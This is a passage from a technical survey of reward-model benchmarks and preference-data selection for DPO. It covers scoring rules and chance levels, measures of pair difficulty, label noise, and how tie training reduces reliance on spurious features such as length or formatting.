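The sixth section, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and the rest on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would do badly on the second measure, even if it ranked both above "brown".

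Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the scoring rule, which requires a model to rank the correct answer above all three wrong ones. If a model gets each comparison right with probability 0.95, and the comparisons are independent, it gets all three right with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. Real comparisons share the same correct answer, so they aren't independent, and the penalty at this level is probably smaller. Still, a fall from 95% to 75% doesn't mean the model gets an extra fifth of individual comparisons wrong.

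The sections also differ greatly in difficulty. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score in the 2025 paper (84.1%), scored 98.4% on staying on topic but 66.3% on precise instructions. In the on-topic section, the off-topic answers came from slightly rewritten prompts, while the correct ones were ordinary answers to the original prompt. In the precise-instructions section, all four answers were ordinary attempts, and a program checked which one met the constraint. Off-topic answers may be easier to spot, but differences in how the answers were produced could also have raised the score.

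### Answers that can be checked

JudgeBench uses questions with verifiable answers in general knowledge, logical reasoning, mathematics and coding. A reward model compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that the best reward model in the original JudgeBench results reached only 64.3%.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts, according to Malik and colleagues. One measures whether a reward model can pick a correct answer from several candidates, on questions from existing tests, so chance accuracy depends on how many candidates are correct. The other measures agreement with human preferences between two answers, where guessing gives 50%. This second part uses new human prompts, but its labels bring back the disagreement among people that RewardBench was designed to avoid.

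Checking correctness makes the label more reliable without requiring a large difference between the writers, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. The mathematics labels in RewardBench were also correct, and a model could still predict them from the box. Correctness is only one of the things people want from an answer, and checking it helps little with creative writing or tone.

### When the prompt changes the right answer

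*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which the better answer depends on what the user asks for, whereas most benchmarks assume that one answer is better for everyone. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in features such as formality, length and technical detail. A language model then wrote four versions of the prompt, each best suited to a different answer. For the task of defining armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

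Under this design, a reward model gains no advantage by judging an answer without its prompt. Each answer is right for one version of the prompt and wrong for the other three. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers the same way every time, so it would get exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right and put the right answer first exactly 25% of the time, the same scores expected from guessing.

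Zhou and Li reworded each prompt twice and measured how often a model ranked the four answers identically across all three wordings. Random rankings would match about 0.2% of the time. But a model that ignored the prompt would always rank the answers identically, so high consistency is a good sign only if accuracy is also high.

Among the 24 model configurations tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97%. It ranked the right answer first of four 49.2% of the time. That figure would have been about 34% if its pairwise comparisons had been independent, which shows that comparisons sharing an answer can be strongly dependent. A much larger general language model had the best result on the four-answer measure, at 49.27%.

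Language models wrote all of RMGAP's prompts and answers and did most of the quality control, while people inspected a random 20% of the tasks. Some labels may therefore be debatable, and the highest achievable score may be below 100%. RMGAP also tests only preferences about style, so a low score doesn't show that a reward model fails to recognise correct answers.

### One reward model on four benchmarks

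Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has scores on four of the newer benchmarks. The last column shows the highest score reported in the same set of papers, with its year.

| Benchmark | What counts as correct | Chance | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Highest reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Correct answer beats incorrect one, across nine style combinations | 50% | 70.1% | 85.5% (2025) |
| JudgeBench | Correct answer beats incorrect one | 50% | 62.3% | 78.6% (2025) |
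| RewardBench 2 | Correct answer ranks first of four, except in Ties | 25%, except in Ties | 73.1% | 84.1% (2025) |
| RMGAP, pairs | Requested style beats another style | 50% | 64.7% | 70.0% (2026) |
| RMGAP, four answers | Requested style ranks first | 25% | 42.1% | 49.3% (2026) |

The raw percentages are misleading because the chance levels differ. Dividing a model's gain over chance by the largest possible gain puts them on a common scale. The Skywork model gets about 64% of the possible gain on RewardBench 2, 40% on RM-Bench, 29% on RMGAP pairs and 25% on JudgeBench. The RewardBench 2 figure is approximate because Ties has its own scoring rule. Even so, RewardBench 2 was the easiest of the four for this model, despite its lower chance level.

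Scores on RewardBench's successors have also started to rise. When RM-Bench came out in October 2024, the highest average score on it was 70.1%. In 2025, a model from Wang and colleagues that writes a critique before giving a score reached 85.5% by averaging 32 attempts per answer. On JudgeBench, the same approach with different training data raised the best reward model score from 64.3% to 78.6%. Today's best scores may be considerably higher, since the field moves fast.

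Part of the progress on RM-Bench came from reward models that were less influenced by style. The Skywork model scored 89.0% on easy comparisons and 46.6% on hard ones, in which style favours the wrong answer, a gap of 42 points. A conventional reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on multilingual data scored 86.5% and 80.0%, a gap of less than 7 points. Its easy score was slightly lower, so the gain came from the hard comparisons. This suggests that a rising score reflects something more useful than fitting the benchmark's artifacts.

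Gains on one benchmark needn't carry over to another. Skywork's second-generation model of the same size, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 11.0 points higher than the first on RewardBench 2 but only 3.3 points higher on RMGAP's pairwise comparisons. Getting better at recognizing generally good answers apparently did little to help it follow a user's stated preference.

### What an easy benchmark can still detect

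Defenders of easy benchmarks can argue that these tests still catch broken reward models. A reward model that scores Alpaca 7B's answers above GPT-4 Turbo's is probably faulty, and a quick test can reveal this before anyone pays for further training.

When Lambert and colleagues calculated DPO rewards on RewardBench with the wrong starting model, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, as it should on a useful test when the setup is faulty. The safety section also exposed one-sided models. PairRM correctly preferred a helpful answer for 95.2% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, but it chose the refusal for only 9% of dangerous requests and 1% of offensive ones, so it evidently favoured compliance whatever the request. Because the section included pairs in which refusal was the wrong choice, it could also identify models that tend to refuse everything.

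RewardBench works as a quick check only if a low score reliably indicates a broken model. On the mathematics subset, Claude 3 Opus scored 61.1% and would have looked more broken than a 1.4-billion-parameter model that was barely better than chance at code. A high score on this subset is also unreliable, because a reward model that had learned only to favour boxed answers would get 100%. A developer who wants to keep using RewardBench as a quick check could first put both answers to each mathematics problem in the same format.

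## What easy and hard pairs teach

Developers can rank preference pairs by difficulty and train on only some of them, but researchers disagree about which ones to use. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some aim for the widest gap in quality between the two answers, while others prefer minimal differences. Part of the disagreement is over what "difficult" means, since researchers measure it in at least four ways.

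### Four measures of difficulty

| Measure | Formula | The pair is hard if |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap | s(chosen) − s(rejected), where s is a judge's rating | the gap is small |
| Implicit reward gap | r(chosen) − r(rejected), where r is the implicit reward from a DPO model | the gap is small or negative |
| Learned step | First training step after which the implicit reward gap stays above a threshold δ | the step comes late |
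| Disagreement | 2k(n − k) / [n(n − 1)], where k of n raters prefer one answer | the value is high |

The rating gap takes no extra work to obtain when a dataset already includes ratings. The implicit reward gap is the DPO margin, and a developer can calculate it with a model other than the one to be trained. The disagreement formula gives the chance that two randomly drawn raters prefer different answers. It equals 0 when three raters agree and 2/3 when they split two to one. The raters can be models instead of humans.

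In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) define the learned step on held-out pairs, with δ set to 0.4. Finding this step requires testing the model after every update, so they substitute validation loss, which takes less computation. They train a model on half of the data, calculate −ln σ(margin) for each pair in the other half, and average the results over three random splits.

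In one pair from their data, the prompt is to give the sum of 62944725 and 438869736559012 as an equation with no commentary. The chosen answer is correct, while the rejected one adds a sentence and gets the sum wrong. Suppose a judge rates the chosen answer 9 and the rejected one 2, and three annotators all prefer the chosen answer. The rating gap is 7 and the disagreement is 0, so the pair is easy by both measures.

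Now suppose a small DPO model can't add such long numbers and has learned to favour full sentences. If training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 7, the implicit reward gap at β = 0.1 is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. The loss is 0.97, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both answers the same reward, so the same pair is hard for this model. These numbers are invented, but the real pair was harder than average for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

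A pair that is hard by rating gap can still be easy for a model to separate. For example, a model can quickly learn to separate two answers rated 8 and 7.5 if the preferred writer always uses headings.

Some measures of difficulty agree closely. Average learned step and average validation loss had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 in each of the four models that Gao and colleagues tested. However, GPT-4 rating gaps overlapped heavily between pairs with low, medium and high validation loss. Two studies that train on "easy" pairs can therefore select quite different pairs if they measure difficulty differently.

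### Keeping the hardest pairs or dropping them

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) argue for keeping the hard pairs. Among pairs with a positive margin, those with margins closest to zero have the largest gradient weight, so the model should learn most from them. The researchers used an existing DPO model to rank the pairs in four datasets by implicit reward gap and kept the 10% with the smallest gaps. They then trained 2-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on RewardBench.

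| Training dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences from Reddit) | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The hardest tenth always beat a random tenth, but it beat the full dataset only on SHP. The results also varied by subject. With Skywork data, using the hardest tenth instead of all the pairs raised the Chat Hard score from 68.9% to 77.9% but lowered the Reasoning score from 83.5% to 61.4%. A random tenth also lowered Reasoning, to 63.4%, so having less data explains most of that loss.

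Qi and colleagues also used the selected pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers with reference answers. Training on the hardest tenth of the pairs beat training on the full data in seven of eight comparisons (four datasets, each with two versions of the win rate), by up to 2.7 percentage points. Keeping about 10–15% of the pairs worked best. On SHP, keeping only 5% lowered the reward model's score to 62.8%.

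Gao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that adding the pairs with the highest validation loss made the models worse. Keeping only the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral 7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Llama 3 8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%.

Gao and colleagues attribute the harm from hard pairs to limited model capacity. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep, starting with the easiest, rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. But dropping hard pairs also lowered Mistral's score on the school mathematics test GSM8K, from 30.4% after training on all of UltraFeedback to 14.5% after training on the easiest half. With the easiest 60%, the score was 28.6%. They attribute the drop to both the loss of mathematical examples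 and the model's tendency to give correct answers in a conversational style that the scoring program didn't accept.

Some of the improvement in win rate may also come from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their method tends to favour. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for this, also rose in their tests, from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama. When Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the method on Llama with a newer judge in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, the ordinary win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. In that test, the easy pairs seem to have taught the model mainly to write longer answers.

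The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Qi and colleagues measured difficulty with a model that had already had preference training, while Gao and colleagues used models like the one they were about to train. On UltraFeedback, where both studies trained models with DPO, Qi and colleagues got practically the same length-controlled win rate from the hardest tenth of the data (18.4%) as from all of it. Their method also outperformed one they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but they gave that method only 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues had kept 50% and warned against keeping too little.

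### Another use for small-gap pairs

Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three levels by rating gap and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Pairs with wider gaps led to higher win rates, lower training loss and higher preference accuracy. Accuracy was higher partly because answers that differ more are easier for a model to rank.

When the two answers in a pair are very similar, DPO tends to lower the probabilities of both. Pang and colleagues therefore developed MixDPO, which starts with DPO on the easier pairs and then uses supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 hardest pairs, those with rating gaps below 0.5. This second stage ignores the rejected answer and trains the model to imitate the chosen one.

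MixDPO raised Llama's length-controlled win rate from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but on Arena-Hard, a test with more demanding prompts, it lowered the win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%. Using supervised fine-tuning for all pairs with gaps below 1 lowered the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, and raising that threshold to 1.5 lowered it to 3.8%.

These results suggest that the chosen answers in small-gap pairs can be worth imitating in moderation. They don't show that the small difference between the two answers teaches anything, since supervised fine-tuning never uses the rejected answer. Pang and colleagues trained Llama with DPO on 2,000 pairs whose answers had identical ratings, so the ratings didn't support the preference labels. Llama's ordinary win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% when both answers were rated highly, and to 7.6% when both were rated poorly.

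### Wrong labels among the hard pairs

A wrong label can have a large effect on training because its gradient weight grows as the model gets better. Suppose 990 of 1,000 pairs have correct labels and the model ranks them with margins of 5. The other 10 pairs have wrong labels, so when the model ranks them correctly with the same confidence, their margins are −5. The correctly labelled pairs have a combined gradient weight of 990 × 0.0067 = 6.6, and the mislabelled pairs have 10 × 0.993 = 9.9. The mislabelled 1% therefore supplies 60% of the total weight. Each pair's effect on the model also depends on the size and direction of its gradient, but once the model has learned the easy pairs, they do little to counteract the wrong labels.

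Measuring difficulty by a model's errors also concentrates wrong labels among the pairs rated hard. If 5% of labels are wrong and a model judges 90% of pairs correctly, whether their labels are right or wrong, it disagrees with the label in 14% of pairs. The model is wrong in 9.5% of pairs and the label is wrong in the other 4.5%. Wrong labels therefore make up 32% of the apparent errors, compared with 5% of the dataset.

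To test whether wrong labels explained their results, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. This didn't help, and they concluded that label noise wasn't the main cause. The test is weak, because reversing a whole group makes its labels more accurate only if more than half of them were wrong. In the example above, reversing every disputed label would correct 4.5% of the dataset's labels but make another 9.5% wrong.

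A more informative test reversed just the labels that the reward model ArmoRM selected, and Mistral's win rate rose only from 12.5% to 13.1%. This supports the paper's conclusion if ArmoRM selected the right labels. As evidence against it, hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels, than in a smaller and cleaner dataset.

The pairs Gao and colleagues print show how errors and shortcuts can become entangled. In each of the three easiest pairs, the rejected answer is written in the voice of an excited child, full of giggling and bouncing. In one of the hardest pairs, which responds to a multiple-choice question about World Cup tickets, the chosen answer is written in a similar gushing voice and the rejected answer is just "Yes."

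If a model has learned that the childish voice predicts rejection, the World Cup pair will have a high loss because it contradicts that rule. Its label may also be wrong. Six examples can't show how common this is, but they illustrate a risk in filtering by loss. A filter that removes wrong labels can also remove correctly labelled pairs that contradict the shortcut, which the model needs in order to unlearn it.

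### Separating useful differences from irrelevant ones

The size of the gap between two answers reveals little about how they differ. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) use a method called CLAIR to try to control the differences. The model to be trained writes an answer, which becomes the rejected one. A stronger model then revises it, changing as little as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen answer.

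They applied this to 32,000 prompts, with Llama 3 8B Instruct writing each answer and GPT-4 Turbo revising it. The two answers in a pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer from scratch. The best model trained on the revised pairs gained 7.65 percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. It was trained with a variant of DPO that specifies whether each answer's probability should rise or fall.

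Answers that overlap by 43% can still differ in many irrelevant ways. In one of their examples, the original answer wrongly says that two of five restaurants in a table are in Paris. The revision corrects this to three, but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital and makes the answer longer. GPT-4 Turbo also edited every chosen answer, so traces of its style could reveal the label.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a score for how much of the difference between two answers is useful:

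DCRM = [σ(Δr) − 0.5] / (e + p + 1)

Here Δr is the difference between the two answers' scores from a reward model, e is the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. Suppose Δr is 0.04 in two pairs, which makes the numerator about 0.01. If e is 40 and p is 9 in the first pair, its DCRM is 0.01/50 = 0.0002. If e is 400 and p is 99 in the second, its DCRM is 0.01/500 = 0.00002. The first pair scores ten times higher because it has the same gain in reward with about a tenth of the total difference.

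Across the experiments, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in length-controlled win rate, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. Each model also wrote five answers per prompt. For Llama 3.2 1B, choosing the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the widest reward difference raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. Small differences weren't enough by themselves. With Llama 2 7B, leaving the reward difference out of the formula lowered the win rate from 22.4% to 14.8%.

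DCRM depends on its reward model. These experiments used ArmoRM, which almost always chose bold text in the earlier formatting test. Adding bold text takes only a few edits, so a pair that differed only in bolding could get a high DCRM even though a model would learn nothing from it except a shortcut.

Huang and Goyal also tested what happens when the same model always writes the chosen answer. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered the same prompts. One dataset always marked Gemma's answer as chosen, and the other contained the same answers but used ArmoRM's labels, which favoured Mistral's answer about 30% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B started with a length-controlled win rate of 14.2%. Training lowered it to 10.3% with the fixed labels and raised it to 20.0% with ArmoRM's. Since the answers were identical, only the labels can explain the gap. ArmoRM's labels made the writer's identity a weaker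 clue to which answer was chosen, but they may also have been more accurate, and the test doesn't separate these two benefits.

### Contrast and the quality of the chosen answer

Pairs with a wide gap between the chosen and rejected answers often have better chosen answers too. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They scored several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt with a reward model, then built datasets with different combinations of gap and chosen-answer quality. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%.

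| What changed | What stayed about the same | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers | Gap between the answers | +7.1 to +8.7 points |
| Wider gap, through worse rejected answers | The chosen answers themselves | +0.8 to +1.4 points |

In one comparison, raising the average gap from 1.34 to 4.51 added only 0.8 points. Much of the apparent benefit of contrast therefore came from higher-quality chosen answers. Even the datasets with poor chosen answers raised the win rate to between 21% and 24%, which is consistent with the earlier finding that a model can learn from answers weaker than its own.

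Pan and colleagues also derive what a perfectly trained DPO model would do if the chosen and rejected answers were drawn independently:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [π_c(y) / π_r(y)]^(1/β)

Here π_c and π_r are the probabilities of answer y among the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt. As in Chen and colleagues' formula, the exponent greatly magnifies the ratio when β is small. This happens whether y is more common among the chosen answers because it is correct or because it follows one writer's favourite template.

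### Why the results clash

| | Useful training pair | Harmful training pair |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | A subtle distinction, such as one wrong term in an otherwise good answer | A wrong or arbitrary label |
| Large gap | A clear lesson, such as a correct sum against an incorrect one | A shortcut, such as a style that only one writer uses |

A rule that keeps only pairs with small gaps, or only pairs with large gaps, selects both kinds of pair in its row, so its effect depends on the mix of the two, which varies between datasets. Hard pairs should help most when labels are reliable and the easy pairs contain strong shortcuts, and do the most harm when labels are noisy. This would also fit the safety experiments in which moderately separable data worked best. It remains a hypothesis because none of these studies varied label noise and shortcuts independently.

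Some developers set minimums for both answer quality and the score gap between the two answers. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes models that read text from images, keeps a pair if the better answer scores at least 900 out of 1,000 and the gap is at least 200. This should remove many arbitrary labels, but it doesn't address shortcuts. A score that works well for picking answers also doesn't guarantee good training pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) points out that DPO trains only on the pairs a score produces, so choosing the best answer is a different task from constructing a useful comparison.

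### Reading accuracy by difficulty band

Average accuracy doesn't show where a model makes its mistakes. Suppose two reward models each score 90% on 1,000 held-out pairs labeled by individual annotators. The table groups the pairs by rating gap and includes the highest accuracy a model judging quality could reach, given how often annotators disagree.

| Rating gap | Pairs | Ceiling from disagreement | Model A | Model B |
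|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 68% | 65% | 90% |
| Medium | 300 | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Large | 500 | 99% | 97.6% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 91.6% | 90% | 90% |

Model A becomes more accurate as the quality gap grows, and its 65% on small gaps is close to the ceiling. Model B is equally accurate in every band. Its 90% on small gaps is 22 points above the ceiling, while the standard error for 200 pairs is 2 to 3 points. Either the ceiling is wrong or the model is using information other than quality, such as a shortcut or leaked labels. The two models would look equally good from the average alone.

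Model A's 12 errors on large gaps deserve more attention than its 70 errors on small ones. A developer can read all 12 to see whether the labels are wrong or a shortcut misled the model. Low accuracy on small gaps is harder to interpret without new labels. If a fraction ε of a band's labels are wrong at random, a model that judges a fraction a of the pairs correctly will score a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε, so a perfect model scores only 70% when 30% of the labels are wrong.

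Pair difficulty should be measured independently of the model being tested. If a developer sorts pairs by that model's margins, every pair the model gets wrong has a negative margin and falls into the hardest band, so that band will show low accuracy whatever the model has learned. Rating gaps and margins from a separately trained model avoid this problem, although the second model may share the first one's shortcuts.

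Independent ratings are also useful when a fixed rule assigns the labels. Geng and colleagues labelled the larger model's answer as preferred in each pair, and GPT-4o disagreed with about a fifth of those labels. To score 100%, a model would have to favour the larger model's answer even in the pairs where GPT-4o disagreed.

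## When a correlated feature passes for a learned value

Suppose a reward model scores an answer with a weighted sum of two features, quality and a shortcut such as length. In every training pair, the chosen answer is 1 unit higher on both features. The margin is then the sum of the two weights, so any weights that add up to 2 give the same margins, loss and perfect score. These models differ only on pairs where the rejected answer has more of the shortcut feature.

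| Weight on quality | Weight on shortcut | Margin when the features agree | Accuracy | Margin when they disagree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% | −2 | 0% |

This is an identification problem because the data don't determine which model training will produce. Gradient descent from zero weights ends up in the middle row because both features receive the same updates. A penalty on large weights also favours that row. The usual outcome is therefore likely to be a model that has partly learned the intended criterion and partly learned the shortcut.

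### Correct labels and unlimited data

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue that even a large dataset often won't reveal which feature matters, although in most real data the shortcut sometimes points to the worse answer. They study models that add up weighted features, as above. Some features are causal, meaning they determine how good an answer is, and others are spurious, meaning they only correlate with quality. They also assume that margins stay well below 1, as they do early in training.

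For such small margins, the loss −ln σ(m) is close to (m − 2)²/8 plus a constant, so training pushes every margin toward 2. With one causal and one spurious feature, the weight on the spurious feature settles at

b = (2/β) × (Q₂S₁ − CQ₁) / (Q₂S₂ − C²)

Here Q₁ and S₁ are the average differences in quality and in the shortcut between chosen and rejected answers, Q₂ and S₂ are the average squared differences, and C is the average product of the two differences. The sample size doesn't appear in the formula. The weight is zero only if Q₂S₁ equals CQ₁, so Moya and colleagues conclude that it is "generically" nonzero if either S₁ or C is nonzero. If S₁ is zero and C is positive, the weight is negative, so the model penalises the shortcut. The result also covers ordinary reward models, which use the same loss.

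In the next example, every label is correct. The chosen answer is better by 1 unit in half of the pairs (subtle) and by 3 units in the other half (clear). The two answers also differ by 2 units in the shortcut, which points to the chosen answer in 90% of subtle pairs and 90% of clear pairs. The third column below gives the margins from the formula, and the last column shows the results of a remedy described in the next part.

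| Pair | Share of pairs | Margin | Margin after adding ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle, shortcut agrees | 45% | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Subtle, shortcut disagrees | 5% | −0.07 | 0.34 |
| Clear, shortcut agrees | 45% | 2.43 | 2.41 |
| Clear, shortcut disagrees | 5% | 1.11 | 1.72 |

Scoring on quality alone would rank every pair correctly, but clear pairs would have three times the margin of subtle ones, so the margins couldn't all be close to 2. Putting some weight on the shortcut evens out the margins but misranks 5% of the pairs. The model scores 95% on new pairs from the same source. If the shortcut instead pointed to the rejected answer 90% of the time, the model would score 55%.

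### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in their spurious features. They label the winner of each tie at random and leave the loss unchanged. Because the answers are equally good, any margin between them must come from a shortcut.

The loss has a larger gradient for a confident mistake than for a confident success, so random labels do not cancel out. If a shortcut gives one answer a margin of 2, a label that disagrees with the shortcut has about seven times the gradient weight of one that agrees. On average, the updates shrink the margin until it reaches zero.

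In the example, suppose ties whose answers differ by 2 units in the shortcut make up 30% of the data. The weight on the shortcut falls by 47%, the weight on quality rises by 17%, and the model ranks every pair correctly. For the general case, Moya and colleagues prove a bound under some further conditions. If a fraction α of the data consists of ordinary pairs, the weights on spurious features shrink to at most

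αλ / [αλ + (1 − α)σ²]

of their previous size, where λ and σ² measure how much the spurious features vary in ordinary pairs and in ties. With 30% ties, this is 0.70 if the features vary equally in both, and 0.32 if they vary five times as much in the ties. Ties that differ more are therefore more useful.

Counter-shortcut pairs, in which the better answer has less of the shortcut, also reduce the shortcut's weight. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), a blog post about the paper, the researchers acknowledge that each of these pairs has a larger effect than a tie. But developers have to know the shortcut to build them, and using too many can make the model averse to the shortcut. Ties can work on shortcuts that nobody has identified, if some of the tied answers happen to differ in them. Annotators who can mark two answers as equally good already produce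 ties, and the researchers have the impression that some companies discard these ties.

### A small network and a hotel recommender

To see whether the theory holds beyond linear models, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on causal and spurious features that a random nonlinear function had mixed. They tested it on pairs with the correlation reversed. Its accuracy was about 25%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

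When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy on the reversed pairs rose to about 70% once the training set reached 32,000 pairs, while accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed about the same. The ties weakened the shortcut but didn't remove it. The accuracy gap between pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality and pairs where they disagreed narrowed from about 70 percentage points to 45.

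The next test used a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Details such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees didn't matter, but in the training data they correlated at 0.99 with the hotel's true value. The table shows accuracy after DPO.

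| Training data | Correlations kept | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The 92% score in the first row is not enough to predict the two lower ones. Still, a model that relied only on the irrelevant details would have scored close to zero when the correlations were reversed, so the 64% score means this model had also learned a good deal about what makes a hotel better.

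The ties were extra data, which might have helped regardless of their content. Moya and colleagues used the same number of each kind of tie, so comparing the two kinds partly checks for this. Training on ties with large differences gave a score 10 points higher on the reversed test, but only 1 point higher when the correlations were removed. The model in the last row also did better with reversed correlations than with none, which is odd because a model that ignored the irrelevant details should do equally well on both. The tests may differ in difficulty, or the ties may have biased the model slightly against those details.

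In *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up on which ties to use, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that a tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same implicit reward. They therefore first train a model on ordinary pairs, then calculate its margin on each candidate tie and keep the ties with the largest margins, whichever answer the model favours. On a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones.

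The researchers also took pairs from a real safety dataset and added more emojis to the safe answer in most of them. On test pairs where the unsafe answer usually had more emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with the selected ties and 59.3% with random ties. Even with the selected ties, the model got nearly a third of these pairs wrong, although the ties targeted a shortcut that the researchers had inserted themselves.

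### How far the results carry over

The theorem holds only "generically", which excludes the important case where people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with scores that depend only on the causal features. In that case, an exact fit to unlimited data gives the spurious features zero weight, because the linear model can represent the true scoring rule and no other rule has a lower loss. The formula for b agrees with this when margins are small, because Q₂S₁ and CQ₁ are then approximately equal.

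In the example with subtle and clear pairs, the labels are perfectly consistent and several margins are above 1, where the approximation becomes unreliable. With the exact loss, the model makes the same mistakes early in training, but they disappear if training continues long enough, because quality alone can separate the pairs. Soudry and colleagues' theorem implies that the shortcut's share of the weight eventually shrinks toward zero. This correction depends on the 10% of pairs in which the shortcut is wrong, and it can be slow.

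The linear simulations don't settle how much these exceptions matter. In one, the simulated annotators' choices depended on the spurious features, so a model that weighted those features was reproducing the annotators' preferences correctly. In another, the labels depended only on the causal features, yet accuracy on reversed data levelled off just below 50% with up to 50,000 training pairs. That result is hard to reconcile with the argument about exact fits, although the simulation also capped the size of the weights. The theorem is best read as a warning about limited training, which is how developers normally use DPO. The neural network provides better evidence that the problem can persist as data grows.

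The hotel task is also an extreme case, with a spurious correlation of 0.99. That is closer to a dataset in which one model writes every chosen answer than to Chatbot Arena, where format only weakly predicts the label. The model was small, and the researchers knew which details were irrelevant because they had written the rule for a hotel's value. Moya and colleagues list tests on natural preference data as a next step.

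With natural data, someone has to decide that two answers are equally good, and the same shortcut may mislead that person. A commenter on the blog post objected that if labels come from quick judgements of what looks good, and the best available check is a more careful judgement of what looks good, the ties will share the careful judge's errors. The researchers agreed that tie training can't improve on the careful judge, but they expect it to reduce reliance on whatever fooled only the quick one. They present it as a remedy for models that learn the wrong lesson from correct labels, not for incorrect labels.

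### Yes or no to a statement of values

*On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) measures preference accuracy on values directly, using a dataset from Anthropic that covers many personas, including personality traits, political views and moral beliefs. Each persona comes with 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. The prompt asks whether a statement is something the model would say. For a risk-averse persona, the chosen answer is "Yes" to a statement about preferring to play it safe and "No" to one about enjoying large risks.

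Their theory follows the margin of each statement during training. If the model's internal representation g of each statement stays fixed, the margin of a new statement changes at a rate proportional to

Σᵢ σ(−mᵢ) × sᵢ × [g(new) · g(xᵢ)]

where the sum runs over the training statements, mᵢ is the current margin of statement xᵢ, and sᵢ is +1 if it has the same correct answer as the new statement and −1 otherwise. A new statement about wanting secure investments therefore gains margin from training statements that have similar representations and the answer "Yes", and loses margin from similar ones with the answer "No".

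Im and Li prove that, under certain conditions, DPO ranks every training pair correctly after a finite number of steps, and they bound the error on new statements from the same source. The conditions depend on the number of personas and how similarly the responses are structured. With more statements per persona, the model needs less training to reach a given error. The result is useful because most earlier theory assumed that training continues until the loss is nearly zero, but developers usually stop much sooner.

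High accuracy on new statements shows that the model can tell which statements fit the persona, but not that it has become risk-averse. A model that had learned to be cautious and one that had learned to say "Yes" to cautious-sounding sentences would score the same on this test. The theory doesn't separate them either, because it uses only the similarity between representations, which may come from the statements' meaning, topic or wording.

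The model's answer to the question may not even change. Im and Li judge each pair by its implicit reward, so a pair can count as correct while the model still assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer, as in the Everest example.

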